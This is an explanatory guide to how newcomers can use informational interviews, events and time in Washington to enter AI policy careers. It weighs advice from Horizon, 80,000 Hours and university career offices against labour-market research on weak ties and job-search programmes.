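# Informational interviews and in-person networking for entering AI policy in Washington, DC

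## What the guides advise and why contacts matter in Washington hiring

AI policy is the work of deciding how a government should regulate, fund, buy and use artificial intelligence, and carrying out those decisions. In the United States, much of this work happens in Washington, DC. Congress writes the laws and the budget, the White House sets priorities, and departments such as Commerce control exports of advanced chips and set technical standards. Think tanks, which are organisations outside government, research policy and try to influence it. Newcomers usually aim for a job in a federal agency or think tank, or as a congressional staffer. Members and committees of Congress employ these staffers, mostly on partisan terms. Some newcomers start with a policy fellowship, a fixed-term, funded placement in a government office or think tank that often includes training and introductions.

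Career guides for these newcomers advise them to meet people, usually through informational interviews, short conversations in which a newcomer asks someone about their work and field without asking for a job. People in Washington mostly call these coffee chats, and a career guide from George Washington University's policy school also uses the term "networking meeting" (George Washington University, 2023). A newcomer can request one by sending a cold message to a stranger with whom they share no contacts, or through a warm introduction, in which a mutual contact passes on or endorses the request.

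The best-known versions of the advice come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and 80,000 Hours. Horizon runs the career site emergingtechpolicy.org and a fellowship. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), the fellowship places people in Washington for up to two years and connects them with more than 100 other fellows and alumni. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, considers AI policy one of the most promising.

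### How strong the claims are

The two organisations' written advice is more moderate than the common version, "relationships matter more than publications". *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of the field, says that political and relationship-building skills "matter as much as subject-matter expertise". For people who are not yet ready to apply, it first recommends becoming known as someone who understands policy, and it lists writing about AI policy online ahead of attending events and meeting people as ways to do this. It then recommends gaining credentials and, after that, getting good at networking, adding that 20 to 30 coffee chats is not an unusual number.

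An earlier 80,000 Hours article, *The US AI policy landscape*, describes policy as "highly network-driven" and calls the people one meets in a job "incredibly important" for a later career. Both remarks are part of its explanation of career capital, the knowledge, skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs easier to get. Contacts are one component of career capital, and publications and policy memos count towards another. The closest match to the slogan is the article's remark that in Congress, reputation and relationships "often matter more than your title". This ranks relationships above seniority but doesn't compare them with written work.

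Horizon's blurb for a podcast episode on networking, in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Policy Career Guides*, also uses the phrase "highly network-driven" and says a strong network helps people get advice, hear of openings, succeed when they apply and have an impact once hired. Jarom Gordon, a Horizon staff member and former congressional intern, wrote a guide for summer interns in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter, *Launchpad* (2026). Gordon puts targeted one-on-one conversations at the core of networking, but also spends a good part of the guide on the portfolio. Many policy jobs ask for a writing sample (a memo, brief or article that shows how an applicant would write in the job), and Gordon tells interns to spend serious time on one or two very good ones. A departing intern at TechCongress, which runs a technology fellowship in Congress, also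 said relationships open doors "just as much as the content you study" (TechCongress, 2025).

The claim that contacts count about as much as expertise, and perhaps more in Congress, rests mainly on practitioners' experience. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in *How to shape policy from outside government* that it draws its guidance from conversations with "hundreds of hiring managers, policy leaders, and people looking to break in", and 80,000 Hours labels its review a "medium-depth investigation". People who hire can describe their own habits well, but they are less able to say how many applicants got in without knowing anyone, or met dozens of people and still found nothing.

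### The reasoning behind the advice

Politicians and their staff deal with far more issues than they can study, so they "rely heavily on people they trust" to help them form views, according to 80,000 Hours. Earning that trust depends partly on knowing the subject and partly on being likeable. Many decisions also get made in informal conversations before any formal process starts, and people whom nobody thinks to call have no part in them.

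This argument is about influence on the job, but it plausibly extends to hiring. A legislator who will rely on a staffer's judgement about an unfamiliar technology has reason to want evidence of that judgement before making an offer, and a colleague's word is evidence that is easy to get. But it has to come from someone who has seen the applicant think or work. Twenty minutes over coffee provide a little of that exposure, though far less than a summer in the same office. Gordon writes that a strong reference from someone who has watched an intern work "can go a long way", and that employers often read its absence as a warning.

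Contacts also know things that nobody has written down. Horizon launched its newsletter on the premise that the best ideas about working in the field "tend to travel through closed networks". For example, an agency's informal influence over other agencies is much harder to find in a document than its legal powers and budget. Congressional offices differ so much that people describe them as 535 small businesses. In some, junior staff draft legislation and lead meetings, while in others the people at the top run everything. *The US AI policy landscape* directs readers to current and former staff because these differences are hard to research. Written advice also goes out of date as departments reorganise and officials leave, and 80,000 Hours warns that this applies to its own recommendations.

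The information they provide is probably the strongest reason to do informational interviews, because it is useful even if the contact does the newcomer no favours. Someone who learns that a committee handles mostly copyright disputes, despite its name, can drop it from their list and write a better application elsewhere.

According to *Congressional internships why and how to apply*, a guide for prospective interns, personal networks often drive policy hiring, which leaves outsiders in a catch-22 because they need policy contacts to get a first job in the field and need a job in the field to make those contacts. Internships are the standard way out. Interns may spend most of the day answering phones, but they have a recognisable reason to ask staffers for a conversation. Most congressional staff once worked as interns, according to Horizon's podcast description.

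After that, the people someone meets in one job can help them find the next. *Congressional staffing*, an older review by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Julie Chon, who had a large influence on financial regulation at the Senate Banking Committee. Chon entered politics as a volunteer on John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign and became friends with two of Kerry's speechwriters. They helped Chon find a job at the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, which led to one at the Democratic Policy Committee. There Chon got to know Shawn Maher, who later hired Chon onto the banking committee's staff. Chon got to know all of these people through shared work, which creates a stronger acquaintance than an informational interview does.

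*How I got an entry level role in Congress* describes a more ordinary case. The author, who had already interned in Congress, spent about 20 hours a week for three months (roughly 250 hours) looking almost exclusively for entry-level jobs there. Most of that time went to emailing people and asking for short meetings. The search succeeded, though the author credits luck for how short it was, and one successful search can't show how well the same hours spent on applications or writing would have worked.

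80,000 Hours also recommends building a wide range of contacts because it is "rarely obvious which relationships will ultimately matter most". This is partly because attention in policy shifts abruptly. When COVID-19 arrived, specialists who had worked on biosecurity for years became sought-after advisers almost overnight, and anyone who only then began making contacts was late. Elections have a similar effect on whole offices at once.

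Gordon instead advises newcomers to choose people who work at a target organisation or hold the kind of job they want. A contact who hears "I want to stay on the Hill, and I'm interested in press assistant roles" knows which openings to pass on, unlike one who hears only a general wish to work in policy. The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as newcomers let the specific goal guide what they ask for and don't ignore everyone else. Gordon also says that even someone set on one think tank should be nice to people from the Department of Education.

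### Where a contact can affect hiring

A contact can tell a newcomer that a job exists, explain what the office needs, point out an application to whoever is hiring, or vouch for the applicant's work. How much of this is useful, or even legal, depends on the employer. Gordon treats it as normal for a contact to flag someone for a suitable opening, whereas *Networking 101 for Government, Policy & Social Impact Careers*, from the careers office at Washington University in St. Louis, warns students that a contact may offer to flag an application but that "asking is not cool".

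**Congressional offices** leave the most room for personal contacts to influence hiring. Congress sets its own employment rules, and each member chooses their own staff. 80,000 Hours reported in an older review that many offices do not advertise openings and hire almost exclusively from their networks or promote from within, so an applicant without contacts never learns of the vacancy. The review relies on salary figures from 2013, so its account of how offices advertise may be out of date, but Gordon's 2026 guide still describes a legislative director who knows that an allied office is about to have an opening. Formal credentials matter comparatively little, and an able intern can reach an influential policy role in two or three years. Party limits the value of any contact, because staffers rarely switch sides.

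**Think tanks** are private employers with similar freedom, but they hire people to write. Applicants often need a blog post or policy brief to show before anyone will consider them, as Gordon tells interns. A contact may tell an applicant about an opening or explain which topics a team needs people to cover, but the hiring manager will still want to read something the applicant has written. Think tanks are also a route into government. Many junior congressional staffers come from them, and junior researchers sometimes join a new administration alongside a senior colleague who has been appointed.

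**Political appointments** are jobs that the president's team fills with people who will advance its agenda. There are roughly 4,000 across the executive branch, including about 225 in the Executive Office of the President. *The US AI policy landscape* says appointees typically have strong networks that tie them to the administration. They also go through political vetting, and the most senior need Senate confirmation. Connections are close to a requirement at this level, but people build them over years in a party, a campaign or an aligned think tank. An informational interview with an appointee can help a newcomer learn how the process works, but is unlikely to do much more.

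**The competitive civil service** is the permanent, nonpartisan workforce that agencies recruit through open competition, and the law limits what a contact may do to help an applicant. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 requires agencies to select people solely on relative ability, knowledge and skills, after fair and open competition. It forbids officials to give any applicant a preference or advantage not authorised by law, rule or regulation, including by tailoring a job's requirements to suit a favoured candidate. It also bars them from considering a recommendation unless it is based on the recommender's personal knowledge or records and evaluates the applicant's work, ability, character or suitability. A former supervisor can meet that standard much more easily than someone who met the applicant once.

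None of this stops a civil servant from describing the office's work or pointing to a public announcement. Information is useful to applicants because agency hiring is slow, the formatting rules are strict and the criteria can be idiosyncratic. Horizon's guide to researching federal agencies, according to its podcast description, includes informational interviews as one of four stages, between desk research and an action plan. Hiring practice may also be moving away from the statute's ideal. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that some analysts see elements of political vetting in the Trump administration's recent changes to civil-service hiring. If they are right, political ties, which are different from ordinary professional acquaintance, would matter more in hiring for these jobs.

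The guides emphasise contacts partly because of which of these employers they favour. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in AI policy with a low-level civil service job, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. It points newcomers towards Congress, think tanks and fellowships, most of which have wide discretion in hiring. Fellowships are a partial exception, since applicants can get in through a public application and build a network afterwards. A fellowship can also bypass many of the standard hurdles in agency hiring.

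### What labour-market research adds

For half a century, social scientists have studied how contacts affect job searches. The main studies cover labour markets at large and did not sample applicants for AI policy jobs or test informational interviews. They can therefore support or weaken the general idea that contacts help people find jobs, but they cannot show how much following the Washington advice helps.

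The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied how people find jobs through contacts in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) and the book *Getting a Job* (1974). He surveyed 282 men in professional, technical and managerial jobs in Newton, a suburb of Boston, who had recently changed employer. About 56 percent had found the new job through a personal contact, just under a fifth had applied directly, and a similar share had used advertisements, agencies and other formal means. Fifty-four of the men who had used contacts also reported how often they were seeing that person around the time they got the tip. About 17 percent saw the contact at least twice a week, 56 percent occasionally, and 28 percent once a year or less.

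Granovetter called such acquaintances weak ties and argued that they help because they pass on new information. Close friends tend to know one another and hear the same news, while an acquaintance moves in other circles and hears of other jobs. This fits the Washington advice to meet people outside one's own group. It applies less clearly to coffee chats with strangers, because many of the helpful contacts were old college friends, former workmates or former employers. They counted as weak ties because they were rarely in touch with the job-seeker, but they had once known the job-seeker well. The survey also covered only people who had found jobs, so it doesn't measure how often looking for contacts succeeds.

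A survey of this kind cannot separate the effect of a contact from the qualities of people who have many contacts. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) could, because it used randomised experiments that LinkedIn had run on the feature that suggests new connections. Different versions of the algorithm suggested more weak ties to some users and more strong ties to others, so chance partly determined who connected with whom. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years, during which users formed about 2 billion new connections and started some 600,000 new jobs. The researchers looked at whether people moved to companies where their new connections worked.

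Weaker ties led to more job moves than strong ones, up to a point. When the researchers measured strength by the number of mutual connections, moderately weak ties helped most, while the closest ties and those with almost no shared connections helped less. When they measured it by how much two people interacted on the site, the weakest ties helped most. The mutual-connection result mildly favors warm introductions over cold messages, since an introduction requires at least one shared acquaintance, but a connection suggested by a website is only a rough proxy for a conversation. The advantage of weak ties was also concentrated in more digital industries, and strong ties did better in less digital ones. Government policy work is mostly in-person office work, so the overall advantage of weak ties may not apply there.

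Whether people can learn to network effectively is a separate question from whether contacts help. In *Effectiveness of Job Search Interventions*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2014) pooled 47 experimental and quasi-experimental evaluations of programmes for job-seekers. Participants' odds of finding work were 2.67 times those in the comparison groups. If 30 percent of a comparison group found jobs, that ratio would imply about 53 percent of participants did. The programmes raised employment only when they combined skills training with efforts to strengthen motivation. Most included several components, such as interview practice, goal-setting and social support, so the average does not isolate the effect of networking.

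A trial by Wheeler, Garlick, Johnson and colleagues (2022), *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, comes closer. The researchers worked with job-readiness programmes for young people in South African cities and randomly chose some cohorts to receive extra training in opening and using a LinkedIn account. Employment at the end of the programme was about 7 percentage points (10 percent) higher in those cohorts, and the gap lasted at least a year. The researchers found better evidence that participants used the site to learn about prospective employers than that they gained referrals, though referrals may have played some part.

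## How to arrange and conduct informational interviews

An informational interview usually lasts no more than about half an hour, and most of the work comes before and after it. A newcomer has to decide what they want to find out, pick people who are likely to know, write to them, prepare questions and then use the answers.

### Setting a goal and choosing people

In his guide for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Jarom Gordon suggests that interns set aside an hour early in the summer to work out what they want to achieve by the end of it. A useful goal names a type of job and a type of employer. A newcomer whose goal is to "meet three people who work on chip export controls at think tanks, and find out what their research assistants do" can tell whom to email this week, but "get into AI policy" is too vague for that. Gordon advises interns to treat the goal as a first guess and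 revisit it as they learn more.

The best people to ask are often only a few years further into their careers than the newcomer. They hold the jobs the newcomer could get next, and they still remember the hiring process. It is also easier to get a meeting with them than with leading experts, according to Zershaaneh, who collected networking advice from 80,000 Hours' career advisers in 2025.

It makes sense to begin with the people most likely to agree. For an intern, these are colleagues, who already expect to be asked. In *How I got an entry level role in Congress*, the job-seeker regrets meeting one-on-one with only about half of the office during an earlier internship, since almost everyone would have agreed. The next people to ask are those whom colleagues suggest, then alumni of the same university, people from the same state and people who work on the same policy area. A home-state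 connection is especially useful in Congress, where many offices prefer staff who know the places they represent.

Newcomers who know very little about Congress may want to ask former staffers and think tank researchers their most basic questions before they approach current staffers. A current staffer with a vacancy coming up may treat the conversation as a first look at a possible applicant.

### Writing the request

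A cold message has to show a busy stranger quickly why they should reply. Second Day's *The who and how of networking outreach*, a guide for people looking for public-service jobs, lists five elements: who the sender is, what they hope to learn, why they chose this person, a clear request for a call or coffee, and an easy way out. A message to a (fictional) House staffer could look like this:

> **Subject:** Moving from engineering to AI policy in the House
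>
> Dear Dana Rivera,
>
> I test software for a hospital group in Columbus, and I am deciding whether to apply for legislative jobs in the House next spring. You made a similar move from engineering, and your office has just introduced a bill on how agencies buy AI systems. I would like to hear how you judge vendors' technical claims when you have only a day or two to do it.
>
> Could you spare 20 minutes for a call in the next two weeks? I am free most days after 4 pm and can work around votes. If email is easier, I would be glad to send two questions instead.
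>
> Thank you,
> Sam Okafor

The message mentions the job search but does not ask for a job. The newcomer can reuse most of it, as long as they rewrite the sentences about the recipient. When someone offers an introduction, the newcomer can save them work by sending a short paragraph to forward.

If nobody answers, one reminder is enough. George Washington University's *Networking Meetings* recommends waiting 7 to 10 days and then replying to the original email, so that the recipient can see the first request. *Networking & Informational Interviews*, from New York University's Wagner school of public service, recommends waiting two weeks. The shorter wait suits an intern who has only ten weeks in the city. If the reminder fails, a mutual contact who made the introduction may be able to help.

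### Reply rates and the burden on the people asked

Job-seekers report very different reply rates. A TechCongress intern found that almost everyone they contacted was happy to chat, share experiences or point to resources. The job-seeker in *How I got an entry level role in Congress* looked for staffers with a shared university, home state or former employer, but most of those they emailed cold never answered. The intern was already in Washington with a recognised programme, which may explain part of the difference.

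Gallen and Wasserman (2026), in *Informed Choices*, had 100 college students send career questions to 10,000 professionals in finance, management consulting, data science and law. Male and female students were equally likely to get a reply. The experiment's registration, *Gathering Information about careers*, lists a 15 percent reply rate as a planning assumption, between the rates in earlier studies of cold emails to politicians and to venture capitalists. The students sent questions rather than meeting requests, but if the same rate held for coffee chats, someone who wanted 25 of them and used only cold messages would have to write to about 167 people.

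Replies can also depend on who is asking. Gallen and Wasserman cite an experiment in which fictitious students asked university faculty about research opportunities, and the faculty answered women and minorities less often than white men. In another, LinkedIn users were less likely to accept connection requests from fictitious Black users. A newcomer therefore can't conclude much about their message or themselves from a lack of replies.

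Newcomers often worry that they are imposing. Gordon has never met anyone who considers chatting with interns an imposition, but people who do mind are unlikely to tell an intern so, and may just not reply. Sam Anschell, who has a junior job, reports in *Strangers calling* (2025) answering strangers' career questions in about 550 short calls or meetings and brief written exchanges with about 1,000 people over three years. At 15 minutes each, the calls and meetings would take nearly 140 hours, or a little under an hour a week. Many of the people who wrote had lost jobs in international development, so their experience may differ from that of people entering AI policy.

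Anschell has not seen one of these conversations that appeared to be a major cause of a career change. About 40 percent of people said they felt more motivated afterwards, although Anschell notes that some may have said so to be polite. Anschell still considers the time well spent, because even a tiny chance of helping someone into valuable work would justify a few minutes. That is a reasonable view for someone in a junior role who enjoys the calls, but a half-hour call is more disruptive for a committee staffer with a hearing the next day. It therefore helps to offer email as an alternative and finish on time.

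### Preparing for and holding the conversation

Before the meeting, the newcomer should read the contact's biography and some of their recent work, then write down four or five open questions. Generative AI can help with this. NYU Wagner suggests using it to find shared interests and draft questions, but warns against entering private information that someone else has provided. The careers office at WashU says the questions themselves should be ones that neither a website nor an AI tool could easily answer. The following five would suit a congressional staffer who works on AI:

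1. When a company and an outside researcher disagree about what an AI system can do, how do you decide whom to believe?
2. What takes up more of your week than someone outside Congress would expect?
3. Think of the last outside memo on AI that you actually used. What made it useful?
4. What do people with technical backgrounds tend to get wrong in their first few months here?
5. I could apply for entry-level jobs in Congress now or spend a year at a think tank first. What would you want to know about me before recommending one?

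The first three questions are about the work, and the answers can help a newcomer decide whether they would like it and what kind of writing sample to prepare. The fourth helps them find a weakness they can fix before applying. The last gives the contact a real decision to advise on, which usually gets better advice than "Do you have any tips?"

The newcomer also needs a short introduction, which NYU Wagner limits to about 30 seconds. It should cover their current work or study, relevant background and what they are trying to decide. "I test medical software, I've spent a year reading about how agencies buy AI, and I'm trying to choose between Congress and an agency" is enough, since the contact can ask for more.

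Most guides suggest asking for 15 to 30 minutes, though WashU allows 30 to 40 for a meeting in person. People tend to remember a face better than a voice, but a phone call is easier to fit in, and Anschell notes that some people like to take calls while travelling. The newcomer should thank the contact, give the short account and move on to the questions, skipping any that the contact has already answered. George Washington University recommends mentioning the time when five or ten minutes remain, so that the contact can finish or choose to continue. The newcomer should keep their résumé in their bag unless the contact asks for it.

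Advice also depends on what the contact assumes about the person asking. In Gallen and Wasserman's experiment, replies to women who asked about the pros and cons of a career were twice as likely to mention work/life balance as replies to men. The gap remained when students asked about work/life balance directly. In a separate experiment with more than 400 students, reading about work/life balance made them less willing to attend a workshop on entering the career. Neither experiment covered policy jobs, but the same thing could easily happen in an informational interview in Washington. A newcomer who hears that "the hours are terrible" can ask when the contact left work each day last week, then ask two or three other people the same question.

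### Whether to ask for introductions

Guides differ on how to ask for more contacts at the end of a conversation. Gordon says the most important question may be who else the person would recommend talking to about the same topic. Most people will name at least one person, so each conversation can lead to another. George Washington University suggests asking for an email introduction to someone in a particular department. Zershaaneh reports that 80,000 Hours' advisers recommend asking for another name even when someone declines to talk.

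WashU, by contrast, tells students not to ask a contact to make introductions or flag an application, because the contact has already given up valuable time. Someone who introduces a stranger also takes a small risk with their own reputation, and may find it awkward to refuse. However, WashU does suggest asking who the contact's collaborators are and whether the contact has any last recommendations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about asking for introductions or referrals, and much less about asking for names.

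After a first conversation with a stranger, it is safest to ask for a name, for example, "Whose work on this should I look at next?" If the contact names someone, the newcomer can ask, "Would you mind if I said you suggested them?" This takes the contact almost no effort, gives the newcomer a better way to open the next message than writing fully cold, and lets the contact offer an introduction.

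A direct request makes more sense when the contact knows the newcomer's work, has already offered to help, or is a friend or former colleague. In *How I got an entry level role in Congress*, the job-seeker asked nearly everyone they knew from an earlier stay in Washington to connect them with people in Congress. Requests to flag an application are best kept for people who can honestly say something about the applicant.

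### After the conversation

The newcomer should thank the contact within a day or so of the interview, mentioning one specific thing they learned and what they plan to do about it. They should also write down the date, the main points, any names the contact suggested and the next step. A simple spreadsheet is enough. After ten conversations, they can use it to see where people agree, and when a job appears, they can check who might know the office.

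Guides differ on how often to follow up. *How I got an entry level role in Congress* recommends a simple update every one to three months, because the job-seeker lost several contacts by not sending any. Anschell thinks one or two follow-up messages are plenty, and WashU sees no need to write every three months. A good compromise is to write when there is news, such as an application, a new internship or the result of following the contact's advice. Only about 10 percent of the people Anschell spoke or wrote to sent an update or further question, so even one message is likely to stand out.

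A later message can matter more than the first chat. The congressional job-seeker got their job after emailing a contact about a different vacancy. The contact mentioned an unadvertised opening in their office. The job-seeker interviewed the next day and received an offer about a week later.

### How many conversations to have

The 80,000 Hours figure of 20 to 30 coffee chats describes what people do when they are trying to enter a new part of Washington or work out which role would suit them, and is not a target. If it takes an hour to find and contact each person and prepare for the chat, and the chat lasts half an hour, 25 chats take almost 40 hours.

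Gordon jokingly measures the value of networking conversations in "microhires", each a one-in-a-million chance of eventually getting a job. The guide values a targeted one-on-one chat at 8,000 microhires (a 0.8 percent chance) and a typical conversation at a large networking event at 600 (0.06 percent). An editor's note at the top of the guide warns of "wholly made-up data", but the invented numbers are useful for showing how small chances add up.

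If each chat has a chance *p* of leading to a job and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* chats leads to a job is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 25 targeted chats, this is 1 − 0.992²⁵, or about 18 percent. For 25 event conversations, it is about 1.5 percent. Someone would need about 87 targeted chats or about 1,155 event conversations to have a 50 percent chance.

80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job* cites the career writer Richard Bolles's estimate that emailing a résumé cold to a company has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a job. Gordon's figure for a targeted chat is eight times as high. But if a chat also takes eight times as long as sending a résumé, the two methods give the same chance of a job per hour spent.

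The model omits several things that matter in practice:

- **Referrals.** One chat can lead to three more, or to a contact who passes on an opening months later. Second Day reports that upwards of 90 percent of its fellows found their first full-time role in the field through some kind of connection. That figure includes friends and mentors who coached them, and fellows of a career programme have more such people than most applicants.
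- **Learning.** The twentieth conversation should go better than the first, and what someone learns can improve an application to an office where they know nobody.
- **Differences between contacts.** Suppose that five of the 25 people each offer a 4 percent chance and the other 20 offer none. The average is still 0.8 percent and the total is still about 18 percent, but all of it comes from five people. A newcomer who can identify them in advance saves 20 conversations.
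- **Overlap.** Five people in the same office probably know about the same vacancy, so talking to all of them adds less than the formula implies.

It therefore makes more sense to decide when to stop based on what the conversations produce. If the last four people gave the same advice and suggested people already on the list, another chat with a similar person will probably add little.

### A case with more than 60 interviews

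In The Space Review's *How to land a space gig*, a job-seeker describes doing more than 60 informational interviews over three months, mostly with people in the Washington area. The job-seeker followed the method in Steve Dalton's book *The 2-Hour Job Search* and asked everyone what trends they saw in the field, what their job was like, what they would do as a young professional entering the field, and what resources to look at next.

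The interviews quickly changed what the job-seeker was looking for. They spent the first month on Congress, where one contact told them to give up because "on the Hill, you only learn about the Hill". They decided the work was too political for them and turned to think tanks, defence contractors and space companies. A month of conversations was a much smaller commitment than taking a job to find this out.

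How much people helped did not depend much on how well the conversation went. The 14 researchers at think tanks and universities gave the most thoughtful answers about the field but rarely offered new contacts, while employees of large contractors readily offered them. One contractor employee offered to flag the job-seeker's résumé even after the job-seeker had confused Space Force with Space Command. Other people stopped replying after friendly conversations. The job-seeker concluded that the aim is "to find helpful people" rather than to make everyone help.

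When the article appeared, the job-seeker was still out of work, and some jobs people had offered never materialised. But the job-seeker had met the article's editor through the interviews. On Gordon's invented scale, 60 targeted chats would give about a 38 percent chance of a job, so an unsuccessful search of this length would not be surprising. A single case can't show whether the interviews were a poor use of time or hadn't led to a job yet.

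### How informational interviews go wrong

If an unprepared newcomer asks what a committee does, the contact may give a short answer, mention the website and end the meeting early. Half an hour of reading beforehand prevents this. Newcomers who talk mainly about themselves may enjoy the conversation and realize only when they write their notes that they learned almost nothing, so it helps to keep the introduction short.

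A hidden request for a job does more damage. If the newcomer asks for advice, then brings out a résumé and asks about vacancies, the contact becomes guarded or refers them to the careers page. Anschell recommends not writing at all if the only goal is a referral. The newcomer can be open about a job search, which helps the contact give relevant advice, but should want the information they asked for.

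Failing to follow up is harder to notice because it has no immediate consequences. Months later, a suitable job appears and the newcomer feels unable to write to someone they never thanked.

Finally, people can keep having coffee chats because they are more pleasant than applying for jobs. A long list of contacts with few or no submitted applications is a sign of this. Progressive Pipeline's *How to get a job*, a guide to political work, says each application and informational interview has a very low chance of leading to a job, and recommends doing as many of both as possible. Dalton's method puts networking before applications, which can work for a congressional office that hires through its contacts. It is less suited to employers with a standard process, such as the government, and 80,000 Hours advises people to "just apply" in those cases. A newcomer who waits for a referral to a fellowship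 may miss the deadline.

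## Events, visits and moving to Washington

Informational interviews can take place by phone as easily as in person, so newcomers who live elsewhere have to decide how much time and money to spend on being in Washington.

### What being there adds to a video call

People who recommend going in person say that being in Washington helps someone meet useful people by chance, see them often enough to become familiar to them, get to an interview at short notice and learn how people in policy talk. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

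Chris Simmons, a lobbyist for Duke University, advises job-seekers to move to Washington first, then sleep on a couch and tend bar until an interview comes up. Duke Graduate School's *Thinking about Working in DC?* (2017) summarises the talk in which Simmons gave students this advice. In Simmons's example, someone passes on a job-seeker's name over drinks, and at 8:30 the next morning a stranger calls to offer an interview in 30 minutes. An applicant in Iowa who asks for a plane ticket will probably lose the chance. But Chris Hughes, a careers adviser at American University, said in Roll Call's *Networking Plays Big Role in Landing Hill Job* (2011) that applicants for congressional jobs probably don't need a Washington address, and that experience in a congressional office or on a campaign counts for more.

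Both advisers spoke before video interviews became common. The job-seeker in *How I got an entry level role in Congress* did all their networking remotely during the pandemic and still got an interview a day after sending a résumé. But they had already spent a semester in Washington, and many of their calls were to people they had met there.

The claim about chance meetings has firmer support. In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) studied emails among 2,834 faculty and postdoctoral researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which closed its campus in March 2020. They counted a link as a weak tie if the two people had no contact in common. The number of new weak ties appearing each weekday fell by 38.7 percent when the campus closed. But the estimated loss over the next 16 months was too uncertain to distinguish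 from zero, and the only clear drop was between people in different labs within 150 metres of each other.

An internship in Washington puts a newcomer within 150 metres of policy staff all day, and a borrowed desk in a shared office might, but renting a flat in the city doesn't by itself.

For a single conversation, a video call may work nearly as well as meeting in person. In an experiment in *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions*, participants trusted a stranger working with the researchers about equally face to face and on a live call, but less in a recorded video. The experiment didn't test whether people remember a caller months later, as a job-seeker needs them to.

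Distance seems to hinder making new contacts more than keeping old ones. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, a survey of early-career researchers, 67.5 percent said the pandemic had harmed their ability to network, while the harm to existing collaborations was slightly less severe. This is weak evidence because the pandemic disrupted more than meetings, but it is consistent with meeting people once in person and then keeping in touch by email.

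Research on scientific conferences is mixed. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) reports that scientists who interacted in assigned sessions were more likely to start productive collaborations, whether they met in person or online. Daniel Abrams, who later compared the two formats, argues in Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) that in-person conferences have value, especially when organisers group people well. Neither study concerns hiring, but both suggest a newcomer should prefer events that put people into small groups.

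The argument for learning how people talk is based on practitioners' experience. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon's newsletter *Launchpad* that even an expert may not know which committee to approach or "what a good meeting with a staffer looks like". Such an expert can lose credibility by seeming not to take the staffer's time seriously. Online panels can teach the vocabulary, but a newcomer learns more about meetings by sitting in on some.

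### Choosing and using events

Events in Washington differ mainly in how much chance they give newcomers to talk to people. At a congressional hearing, members question witnesses while the public listens. Hearings are a good way to learn what a committee cares about, but most are also available online. Briefings and forums on Capitol Hill are often a series of talks. One in July 2026, listed in ITIF's *Capitol Hill Conference on AI, Cyber, & Tech Policy Priorities* (2026), consisted of 10-minute speeches in a House office building.

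Some think tank panels are open only to invited guests. Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* (2025) was one, but it was streamed, so anyone could watch and email a speaker the next day. Conferences leave more time for conversation. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a two-day meeting in Washington of more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists. Receptions are mostly for talking. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, hosted a three-hour reception with Horizon.

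Many events are less formal. One autumn, an intern at TechCongress went to a Capitol Hill panel on federal IT systems, a book launch in a bar and an end-of-fellowship party at a mini-golf venue. DC AI Guide's *Your guide to DC's AI policy community* recommends free discussion walks for beginners and a newsletter, *Beltway Bits*, that covers technology and AI events.

80,000 Hours' *How to network towards a more fulfilling career* favours networking but says dedicated networking events are usually not the best option, because people start with little in common, the events are often awkward and attendees are "often not the most useful to meet". It instead recommends meeting people through introductions, shared interests and events that friends organise. It also suggests hosting drinks for 10 to 15 people on a weekday evening, after getting five friends to commit.

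The same organisation's review of AI policy careers tells newcomers to go to relevant conferences and events. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the event has a subject. After a panel on how agencies buy software, attendees can discuss what they heard instead of having to find a topic, as they would at a general mixer. A newcomer with one free evening should probably choose a 30-person panel on their own policy area, with drinks afterwards, over a reception for 300.

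Gordon considers events valuable insofar as people use them to set up coffee chats, since a later email can refer to the place where the two met. It helps to pick two or three people from the speaker list, prepare a question for each, and leave the longer discussion for another day. The follow-up can be very short:

> We spoke after Tuesday's panel about why agencies struggle to test vendors' claims. You mentioned a pilot that went wrong, and I would like to hear what your team changed afterwards. Could you spare 20 minutes next week, by phone or in person?

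### From a video call to a degree

Horizon's Career Accelerator is remote, which makes early travel to Washington less necessary. It lasts nine months, from September 2026 to May 2027 in the current round. Participants get a mentor, help with applications, notice of unadvertised openings and introductions to hiring managers, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Optional training takes up to about five hours a week for four to six weeks, and the rest of the programme usually takes less than two hours a week. Participants can request up to $100,000 to fund, for example, an unpaid policy role, a course or relocation for a specific opportunity. They can apply for the money before securing the opportunity, and Horizon judges each request by its expected career benefit.

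Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation hold a three-day workshop in Washington, most recently on August 21–23, 2026, for people who only want to find out whether the work suits them. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) says the organisers pay for all travel and accommodation and require no policy experience. Participants meet officials, congressional staff and think tank researchers, and have time to talk to hiring managers. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants, and nearly 90 percent said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards. Some participants now work at or with the White House science office and leading think tanks, but the organisers had selected promising people to begin with.

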